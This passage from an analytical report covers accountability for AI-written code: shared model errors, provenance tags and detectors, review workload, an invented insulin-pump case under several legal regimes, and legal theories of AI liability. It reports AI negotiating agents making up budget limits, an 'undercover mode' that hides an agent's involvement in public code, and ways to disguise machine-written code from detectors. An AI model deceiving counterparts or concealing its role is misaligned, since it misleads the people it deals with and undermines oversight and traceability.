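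Majority voting among three programs still helped, cutting the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst trios failed on 419 inputs. The experiment used only one specification, parts of which are ambiguous, so other programs might show more or less overlap.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested solutions from twelve models to 224 contest-style problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if mistakes had been independent. When all the solutions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. More capable models may not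 solve this problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable.

Agents can also spread a mistake within one company's code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports tests in which agents added new applications to projects that already contained similar, vulnerable ones, as well as tests on real C and C++ projects. When asked to explain their choices, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed existing code, and in 69.9% they recognised the vulnerability they had introduced. If copying is the cause, a machine could reproduce a flaw that a person originally wrote, and it would be misleading to count that flaw as the machine's mistake.

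Shared mistakes can make machine-written code more dangerous even if it has fewer mistakes on average. Suppose 1,000 boiler models each need a cut-off routine. If different engineers write the routines independently, and each has a 2% chance of making a dangerous mistake, about 20 routines will be faulty. The chance of more than 50 is negligible. Now suppose one AI model writes all 1,000 and has a 1% chance of making the mistake, but if it does, it repeats it in every routine. The average falls to 10 faulty routines, but there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that all 1,000 are faulty. These figures are invented and the case is extreme. The experiments suggest that real models fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared mistakes.

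Repair firms and insurers can cope with 20 scattered failures much more easily than with 1,000 in the same cold week. If the mistake is a security flaw, an attacker who learns to exploit one boiler can use the same method on all of them.

Human-written software has this problem too, because thousands of products use the same open-source libraries. But a library has a name and a version number, so a manufacturer can look up whether its product contains a faulty one. When a model repeats a mistake in routines it wrote separately for different companies, nothing in the products shows that the routines came from the same model. Provenance records that name the model would let manufacturers search for other copies of the mistake. This was one reason the Linux maintainers recorded model versions before they gave up the practice.

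### Can anyone establish authorship afterwards?

Many coding agents leave a tag in a project's history, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. These tags are reliable when they exist. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), two researchers checked a random sample of changes attributed to AI and confirmed the attribution for all 99 that they could verify.

The absence of an AI tag is much weaker evidence of who wrote the code than its presence. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories and, by combining several methods, found 850,157 changes from Claude Code up to October 2025. A search for the agent's own account found only 3.3% of those. Settings files for GitHub Copilot appeared in 92,276 projects in an earlier snapshot, but fewer than 0.5% of changes showed any trace of it. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points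 out that developers can also turn the tags off and keep using the agent.

Without a tag, an investigator would have to rely on software that estimates from the code itself whether a machine wrote it. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) describes a recent detector and tests it on human code from before AI tools were common. The detector wrongly flagged 17% of individual lines and about 9–10% of blocks as machine-written. Its error rate for whole files was roughly a tenth of the rate for blocks. But people and agents often work on the same file, and then only the less reliable line and block results can show who wrote which part.

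Editing AI-written code makes it harder to detect. Reformatting would not defeat the detector in *From Tokens to Files*, which depends little on layout, but more thorough rewriting might. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) reviews older tests in which detectors lost accuracy on code and on paraphrased text. *Droid* (2025) warns that detectors trained on ordinary machine output are vulnerable to deliberate disguise.

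The clearest figures on disguised AI writing are for prose. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tests commercial detectors on the abstracts of academic papers. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-generated abstracts that had been disguised with a rewriting tool. They also flagged many abstracts that people had written and only lightly edited with AI, and one detector flagged up to 80% of these. Results for code may differ, but a detector that made these errors would mostly catch people who had nothing to hide.

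Even a fairly accurate detector gives poor evidence of human authorship when machines write most of the code. Suppose machines wrote 800 of a product's 1,000 routines, and the detector correctly labels 90% of each kind. It would label 260 routines as human-written, including 80 that machines wrote.

| | Labelled "machine" | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 800 machine-written routines | 720 | 80 |
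| 200 human-written routines | 20 | 180 |

The detector labels 260 of the 1,000 routines as human, but machines wrote 80 of those, so about 31% of the "human" labels are wrong. If machines had written 900 of the routines, close to the share that Anthropic reports for its own code, half of the "human" labels would be wrong. The "machine" labels are much more reliable in the first case, with only 20 of 740 wrong. When machines wrote just 3% of the code, about 78% of the same detector's "machine" labels would have been wrong.

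A company that wants to prove human authorship, for instance to claim copyright, therefore gets little help from a detector. A regulator that uses one to decide which code needs extra checks would do better, but would still miss 80 machine-written routines and wrongly flag one human-written routine in ten. If companies disguised their code and the detector caught only 4% of the 800 machine-written routines, 81% of its "human" labels would be wrong, and the regulator would learn almost nothing from them. A record made while the code is being written is much better evidence, if whoever keeps it has no reason to falsify it.

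### How well do people review machine-written code?

Telling reviewers that a machine wrote the code doesn't necessarily change their judgement. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code in late 2025. The researchers randomly varied whether the author had supposedly used AI and whether the author was supposedly junior or senior. The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, but they rated the same code higher when it seemed to come from a senior colleague. This could weaken a sign-off system if a senior engineer's name on machine-written code reassures the next reviewer.

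The experiment has limits. Nearly all the engineers used AI themselves, and some may have overlooked the label. Butler and colleagues measured ratings and the number of comments, but not how many of the planted bugs participants found. Some participants left no comments even on faulty code until the researchers required at least one.

Other experiments on labels give mixed results. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people reviewed files of about 77 lines with planted faults. All the code was human-written, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent longer on the labelled code but didn't examine it more closely. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a study in which disclosing that an AI model had written the code increased some kinds of checking and improved people's performance. Disclosure may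 therefore help in some settings, but a regulator can't assume it will.

Reviewers also have much more to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of changes per engineer with AI. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review.

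The company coped partly by having people review more changes in total, but mostly by automating review. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all changes. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance, but most of that elapsed time could have been waiting.

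Despite this, developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. This could mean that more human review would not have caught much, or that any faults have not been found yet, and He and colleagues caution that their measures do not cover incidents or long-term problems. The company gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its results may not be typical.

How many changes a contributor submits may matter more than who or what wrote them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. People reviewed less than 30% of the changes from accounts that used automation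 to submit very large numbers of them. Limiting how many unreviewed changes one account can submit would address this without anyone having to establish who wrote them.

### Do AI reviewers help?

AI models are now good at finding bugs in other people's code changes. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested models on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its first five comments 71.9% of the time, at about $3 per change. Five months earlier, the best score was 47.7%, so newer models may well do better.

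Human reviewers had found 50% of the bugs in the test because the researchers deliberately took about half of the bugs from review comments and half from repairs made after the change had gone in. The model found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, so human and AI reviewers together would have caught about 82%.

The AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from a company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project to find. AI reviewers were better than people at finding severe bugs but worse at noticing code that would be hard to maintain. The test counts only known bugs, so it doesn't measure how much time people would waste on false alarms.

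Accountability is difficult mostly because of how people react to AI reviews. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 developers, some of whom started from a review by ChatGPT. Those developers kept 89% of the problems it had raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it had flagged. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but didn't find a greater number of serious ones. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, and a better AI reviewer would direct people to more of the code that needs attention, but they might stop looking anywhere else.

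An AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes an AI writer makes, a problem that aviation's independence requirement is meant to prevent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models judge the work of similar models too favourably. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which AI models reviewed short functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found every textbook bug. For bugs that required specialist knowledge not contained in the code, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function and the model. All five reviews of a function for estimating interest rates flagged something else and described the faulty method as correct. Giving the reviewer a written specification should help with bugs like this, but someone who understands the subject has to write it.

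AI reviewers don't necessarily reduce people's work. Developers in the survey and interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) turned to AI because they couldn't keep up with the volume of changes, but the results don't support the idea that AI removes this difficulty.

### Agents that write whole systems

Almost none of this evidence comes from complete systems. Improta and colleagues studied functions whose human-written versions averaged between 13 and 26 lines. The typical change in Yang and colleagues' test changed 189 lines, and the interceptor program in Ron and colleagues' experiment came with a detailed specification. An agent that writes a building's entire heating control system from a one-sentence goal also decides how the parts fit together, and a fault may lie in how two parts interact even when each looks correct. Yang and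 colleagues' results suggest that AI reviewers are weakest at finding such faults, but nobody has good figures for how often these faults occur or how many people find.

There is also little direct evidence on whether tired or overloaded reviewers trust agents too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of this and of whether session records and similar evidence help reviewers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) use a suitable method on small Python tasks. Their coding agent sometimes produces a fault that passes the automatic checks, and the researchers track where people look and whether they find the fault.

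The same method could work for larger systems. Researchers could give professional teams and coding agents the same specification, budget and tests, then plant further faults in the finished systems. Experienced reviewers would look for the faults under realistic time limits, without knowing who or what wrote each system. The experiment would be expensive, mainly because of the human teams.

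## What the cases share and where they differ

Companies already ship machine-written code without waiting for such experiments, and the rules they face vary widely by field. Suppose a coding agent writes the 300-line routine that calculates each dose for a medical supplier's insulin pump. An engineer looks through it for ten minutes, or two seconds a line, and approves it.

The routine adds the insulin a patient needs for a meal to the insulin needed to correct high blood sugar, then subtracts whatever is still active from earlier doses. One patient needs 6 units for her lunch and 2 for high blood sugar, and has 4 units still active, so she should get 6 + 2 − 4 = 4 units. But she has just changed the battery, which erased the pump's record of earlier doses, and the agent's code treats a missing record as zero. The pump gives her 8 units, and she collapses. The numbers are invented, and real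 pumps use more elaborate formulas.

### One routine under eight sets of rules

Trading and aviation rules don't cover insulin pumps, so the table applies their logic by analogy.

| Case | Does authorship matter? | Who answers | Proof of authorship required | If no human wrote the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Yes | Nobody, since copyright only settles who may stop copying | Evidence of what people wrote, if the supplier sues a copier | Rivals can probably copy the routine |
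| US patents | Yes, for the dosing method | The named inventor, who swears to having invented it | An oath, and in a lawsuit perhaps the agent's logs | No valid patent unless a human conceived the method, but the supplier can still use it |
| EU AI Act | Disputed | The supplier, if the routine counts as an AI system | A record of who or what defined the dosing rules | The supplier may have extra duties |
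| Automated trading (by analogy) | Yes for Singapore's knowledge test, partly for FINRA registration, no for the SEC's limits | The supplier, plus a registered developer under FINRA's rule | What the programmer knew, or who directed the work; none for the limits | The knowledge test may have nobody to examine; a person directing the agent must still register; limits still work |
| EU product liability | No | The supplier | None | The supplier pays just the same |
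| California | Not for who pays | The supplier, usually only if it was careless | None, though the bar on blaming AI applies only if AI was involved | The supplier can't plead that the agent acted alone |
| Aviation software (by analogy) | Only if the supplier wants to skip checks, or must show that the checker was independent | The supplier | Enough to show that somebody other than the developer checked the code | Full checking, or qualification of the agent as a tool |
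| Human sign-off | Not for responsibility, though some projects ban or label AI code | The engineer who signed | The signer's word | The engineer still answers, because an agent can't sign |

The ten-minute review often matters more than authorship. It is irrelevant in an EU claim, where the patient has to prove that the pump was defective and hurt her, but it may be her best evidence if she sues for negligence in California. An aviation inspector wouldn't accept the review as verification, because nobody compared the code with written requirements or tested the pump after a loss of power. Under a rule like the Linux kernel's, the engineer has probably broken a promise to review the code, but the sign-off doesn't show how long the review took.

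### Rights, compensation and prevention

Whether human or machine authorship matters depends partly on the rule's purpose. Copyright and patent law grant rights, and both require a human author or inventor. The EU directive and the California section concern compensation, and neither excuses the supplier because an agent wrote the routine. Among rules meant to prevent harm, authorship is irrelevant to the SEC's limits, matters under DO-178C mainly when a company wants to skip checks, and may decide whether the AI Act applies.

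But there are exceptions among both the rules that protect work and the rules that assign losses. UK copyright law grants a right in computer-generated work that has no human author, and trade secret law protects the dosing routine whether a person or a machine wrote it. Singapore's test for cancelling a mistaken trade determines who bears a loss, but it depends on what the programmer knew.

What a rule requires someone to prove explains these exceptions better than the rule's purpose does. Conception, knowledge and intent happen in a person's mind, so a rule that requires one of them is hard to apply when a machine made the decision. Anyone can establish that a pump was defective or a limit was missing without finding an author, because these are facts about a product. UK copyright law requires only that somebody made the arrangements for the work, which is a fact about conduct. Eight hand-picked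 cases can't prove a general rule, but this explanation also accounts for the difficulty with the computer-crime claim against OpenAI, where the plaintiff has to prove that the company acted "knowingly".

The AI Act's scope is a different kind of exception. The Act is a preventive law, and it may exempt software because people defined its rules. Human authorship was presumably a proxy for explainability. When most machine-derived rules came from training on data, a person could usually explain a rule that a person had written. The proxy fails for the insulin routine, because no human wrote its 300 lines of ordinary arithmetic but a specialist could easily explain them.

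FINRA's registration rule imposes a duty, but it requires a human because only a human can take the exam. A medical version might require a test on insulin therapy, but the engineer could pass it and still approve 300 lines in ten minutes.

### Abbott: treat AI and human behaviour alike

Ryan Abbott, the law professor who argued Thaler's American patent appeal, thinks the law draws too many distinctions of this kind. In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), he proposes a principle of AI legal neutrality, under which the law should not discriminate between AI and human behaviour. He doesn't want rights for machines. In *AI Legal Neutrality*, an excerpt from the book, he calls the principle "an appropriate default" that lawmakers may depart from for good reasons, and says it should not come at the expense of transparency or accountability.

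In BRINK's interview *Should AI be Treated the Same as Humans Legally?*, he applies the principle to copyright. The machine's owner would own the copyright in its output, much as an employer owns what its staff write. The supplier could then stop rivals from copying the dosing routine. He also objects that a careful human driver who causes an accident owes nothing, while the maker of a self-driving car can face strict liability even if the car is safer than human drivers. Once machines become the normal way to do a job, he would hold people to the machines' standard.

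The insulin example shows that a rule can be neutral about who wrote the code or about who does the job. A nurse who miscalculates a dose is generally liable only if she was careless, but under EU law the maker of a defective pump is liable however careful it was. Abbott objects to that sort of difference. The EU directive is, however, already neutral about whether an engineer or an agent wrote the pump's code. A lawmaker can reasonably want neutrality about who wrote the code without wanting it about who does the job, partly because a manufacturer can insure against the harm and improve the product. Abbott himself gives this reason for holding a car's maker liable rather than its owner.

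Craig (2022), in *The Relational Robot*, thinks neutrality is a potentially dangerous default because it relies on a false equivalence between people and machines. She thinks the law should pursue each rule's aims consistently, even if this means treating people and machines differently. On her approach, copyright need not cover the agent's 300 lines merely because it would cover the same lines from an engineer. Somebody would have to show that covering them served copyright's purpose.

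Abbott can answer that he argues from purposes too. He expects neutral treatment to help the law achieve its policy goals, and he accepts exceptions. The two positions are therefore closer than they sound, and they differ mainly in who has to justify treating humans and machines differently. Under Abbott's default, anyone who wants extra checks on all machine-written code has to produce evidence that it is more dangerous, and the evidence so far is weak. His default is less helpful for copyright, because evidence about software faults can't settle a dispute over the purpose of the right.

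### Ayres and Balkin: risky agents without intentions

Many laws make liability depend on intent or knowledge. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn that such laws could protect people who use AI from liability, because AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. They propose objective standards, which either compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do or presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions. The duties would fall on the people and companies that design and use AI. They argue that nobody should "obtain a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent" for a human one.

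A court using this approach would ask whether a reasonable supplier would have released the routine after a ten-minute review, regardless of what anyone there knew about missing dose records. In the Singapore trading case, the approach would support something like Lord Mance's test, which depended on what any reasonable trader would have thought.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal isn't neutral in Abbott's sense, because where the law holds a human liable only for knowing or reckless conduct, they would hold a company that uses AI liable for unreasonable conduct. A firm could then be liable for its AI agent's careless mistake but not for the same mistake made honestly by an employee. They argue that requiring proof of a guilty mind protects human freedom, and that a program has no freedom to protect. People might stop speaking about public figures, for example, if they could lose a defamation suit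 over any careless error, but a program can't be afraid to speak.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think it is a mistake to deny that AI can have intentions in the legal sense. If courts treat an AI system's behaviour as legally meaningless, each person involved can use the system's autonomy as an excuse. In one of their experiments, AI agents regularly made up budget ceilings and cost limits that were not in their instructions over the course of 100 negotiations. If a salesperson did this, the employer might have to answer for fraud, but a negligence standard would treat the AI agents' conduct only as bad design or poor supervision. Gervais and Nay would still hold people and companies responsible, but would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, taking account of how independently and persistently it pursued a goal.

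Ayres and Balkin have a good reply, because their proposal includes a presumption that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. The remaining disagreement matters for fraud and some crimes but hardly matters for the insulin pump, because nobody thinks the agent meant to overdose the patient, and carelessness describes what went wrong at the supplier quite well.

In practice, a jury can't work out from the word "reasonable" how long it should take to review 300 lines of dosing code. Technical standards could help, since they set out what to check and who should check it. Without them, the ten-minute review might look reasonable if every other supplier's engineers were equally rushed.

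### The case for requiring a human author

The usual argument for requiring human authorship in copyright and patent law is that exclusive rights exist to encourage and reward people. Some software projects also require human authorship, although they grant no such rights. NLnet Labs, which makes internet software, requires a human to write all code and documentation. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) studied 281 AI policies from popular projects and well-known organisations, and found that only 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions, while 83.3% permit or encourage it.

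For oversight, the best argument for a human author is that the author is more likely to understand the code. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that ordinary software controls rely on a person who stays with a change and can answer questions about it later. When an agent's session ends, there is "no colleague to ask". Writing code also forces a person to make decisions that a reviewer may not notice. An engineer who wrote the dosing routine by hand would have had to decide what a missing record means, but one who skims the agent's version may never realise that a decision was needed.

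Authorship is a poor test of whether anyone understands the code now, which is also the problem with open-source projects' bans on AI-written code. An engineer could have copied the same mistake from an old program. A defender of the authorship test could fairly reply that most authors understand their code better than someone who reviews it for ten minutes, and that asking for an author takes little effort. But a supplier could also ask the engineer what happens after a battery change, and the answer would show more about the engineer's understanding than knowing who typed the code.

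### The case for extra duties on machine-made work

Supporters of disclosure mainly want to help reviewers. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) gives this as the key reason for disclosure rules in software projects, and describes one project that asks contributors to choose among three levels of AI involvement. *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* comes from a developer who writes some libraries by hand and lets AI generate others that "look perfectly formed" but aren't. With a label, users could see which kind they are getting. The AI Act goes further by making marking compulsory and requiring the mark to be machine-readable, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026).

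Shruti Rajagopalan wants duties for AI agents themselves. Her abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), describes deployments in which nobody can identify the developer or the company running the agent. She finds that ordinary liability rules, from negligence to strict liability, all fail in these cases because there is nobody to hold responsible. Her remedy borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships and trucks. It includes registering and identifying agents, requiring money to cover the harm they cause, keeping records of their history, and providing a way to suspend them.

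This argument matters little for the insulin pump, since the patient knows who sold it. It would matter if an agent with no known operator were selling dosing software online. Registering an agent also doesn't mean labelling everything it writes, just as registering a truck doesn't mean labelling every parcel it delivers.

The kernel debate already raised the main objection to disclosure duties, that they penalise honest contributors. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, analysed 14,300 code changes and found that those explicitly crediting an AI tool drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments. Only 29.5% gave such credit. Kraishan found the changes by searching for the names of AI tools and related terms, which missed people who never mentioned AI, so the true rate of disclosure is probably lower. The extra attention was modest, though, and the tone of the responses stayed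 neutral. A supporter of disclosure could reply that the rule is meant to prompt more questions, which the insulin routine needed.

### How companies can game each kind of rule

A human-author rule encourages false claims of human authorship. The supplier could register the dosing routine as the engineer's own work, or tell a regulator that the engineer defined its rules, which might keep the routine outside the AI Act. Abbott told BRINK that he listed an AI system as the inventor on patent applications partly to stop people from taking credit for work that machines had done.

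If liability depends on what somebody knew, a company can benefit from blaming the machine. The supplier could truthfully say that nobody there decided to treat a missing record as zero. That defense would not help it under the EU directive, and California bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted alone. Courts may reject similar excuses without a special law. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that Google is liable for its AI search summaries, in which the court rejected the argument that users can check the answers themselves. But a rule based on knowledge also rewards a company for keeping its staff ignorant, for example by limiting reviews to ten minutes. Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness standard would remove this advantage, because it would judge the company by what a reasonable supplier would have checked.

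Rules that add duties when a machine is the author encourage companies to hide the machine's involvement. *Inside Claude Code* reports that leaked source code for Anthropic's coding agent contained an "undercover mode", which lets it add files to public projects without any sign of its involvement. Trend Micro describes the mode as a way to prevent leaks of internal information, such as model codenames, when staff contribute to public projects. Whatever the purpose, readers of the project's history can't see that an agent took part. A project can also remove this record for good reasons. Hora and colleagues found that the project behind Requests, a popular Python library, tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags and take ownership of every line. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it removes information needed to trace a model's repeated mistakes.

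Strict liability gives companies the least reason to lie about whether a human or a machine wrote the instructions, because they owe the same either way. They may still want to hide test results that show a defect.

A company can also give conflicting accounts of who wrote the instructions. The supplier might tell the Copyright Office that its engineer wrote the routine, then tell the injured patient's lawyers that an agent did. Each account would help the supplier where it was given, and the Copyright Office might never learn of the second. But the patient's lawyers could look up the registration and question the engineer about the contradiction under oath.

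Better records would make all of these tactics harder. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed file that links each code change to the agent sessions behind it and names an accountable owner. If somebody edits the file, the signature no longer matches. They concede that a signature doesn't prove the record was complete or true. It also doesn't stop anyone from deleting the file, so they would block the release of any code whose record is missing. This is sensible, but they work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases, and their paper describes a design without reporting how well it works in practice.

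The supplier may not have the records it needs. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, writes that the organisation with the legal duty to explain an automated decision often lacks the evidence to do so. If the agent runs on its provider's computers, the provider may hold the session logs. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), which analyses 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, notes that accountability often depends on terms of service. A supplier that wants the logs after an accident should therefore obtain the right to them before it starts using the agent.

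### Who wrote the code and who could have stopped it

Knowing exactly who wrote the instructions would not be enough to decide who is responsible for the overdose. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) illustrates this with a simpler accident. An AI model adds a division by zero to a university's enrolment program, a developer approves the change without reading it closely, and a student can't enrol. The model wrote the faulty expression, but that doesn't settle who should have caught it or who has to get the student enrolled. Camargo would look for a relevant contribution, a duty, and evidence connecting the two before holding anyone responsible.

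Several people at the insulin supplier could have prevented the overdose, although none of them wrote the code:

- The engineer could have noticed how the routine handled a missing record, given enough time and some knowledge of how pumps fail.
- A tester could have found the fault without reading any code, by giving a dose, changing the battery and requesting another dose.
- A designer could have added a separate limit on how much insulin the pump delivers in a few hours.
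- A manager could have allowed more than ten minutes for the review, or refused to release the pump without a proper test.

Reading every line was therefore not the only way to stay in control. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) discusses the programmer Robert C. Martin, who wrote a well-known guide to clean code and announced in July 2026 that he no longer read any of the code his agents wrote. He relied on layers of tests and other constraints, though he has since retreated from part of this approach. Seemann first asked how anyone could then know that the code was correct, but he realised that reading code had never been foolproof either. Martin's method would have caught the insulin fault if somebody had thought to test a battery change, but not if the agent had also chosen all the tests and assumed that the pump never lost power.

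People seem able to separate authorship from responsibility. Camargo cites a study of 30 people who felt less ownership of code as AI contributed more to it, but whose willingness to answer for software in use stayed fairly stable. Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues examined, 122 make the human contributor accountable, and none says that contributors are not accountable. But one project tells contributors that they "do not need to fully understand every line" an agent writes. Someone who sincerely accepts responsibility on those terms may still not know how to fix the code.

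Records can also point to the wrong person. The format that Kainan and Hershman propose has fields for the accountable owner and the reviewers, but not for the manager who decided that ten minutes was enough.
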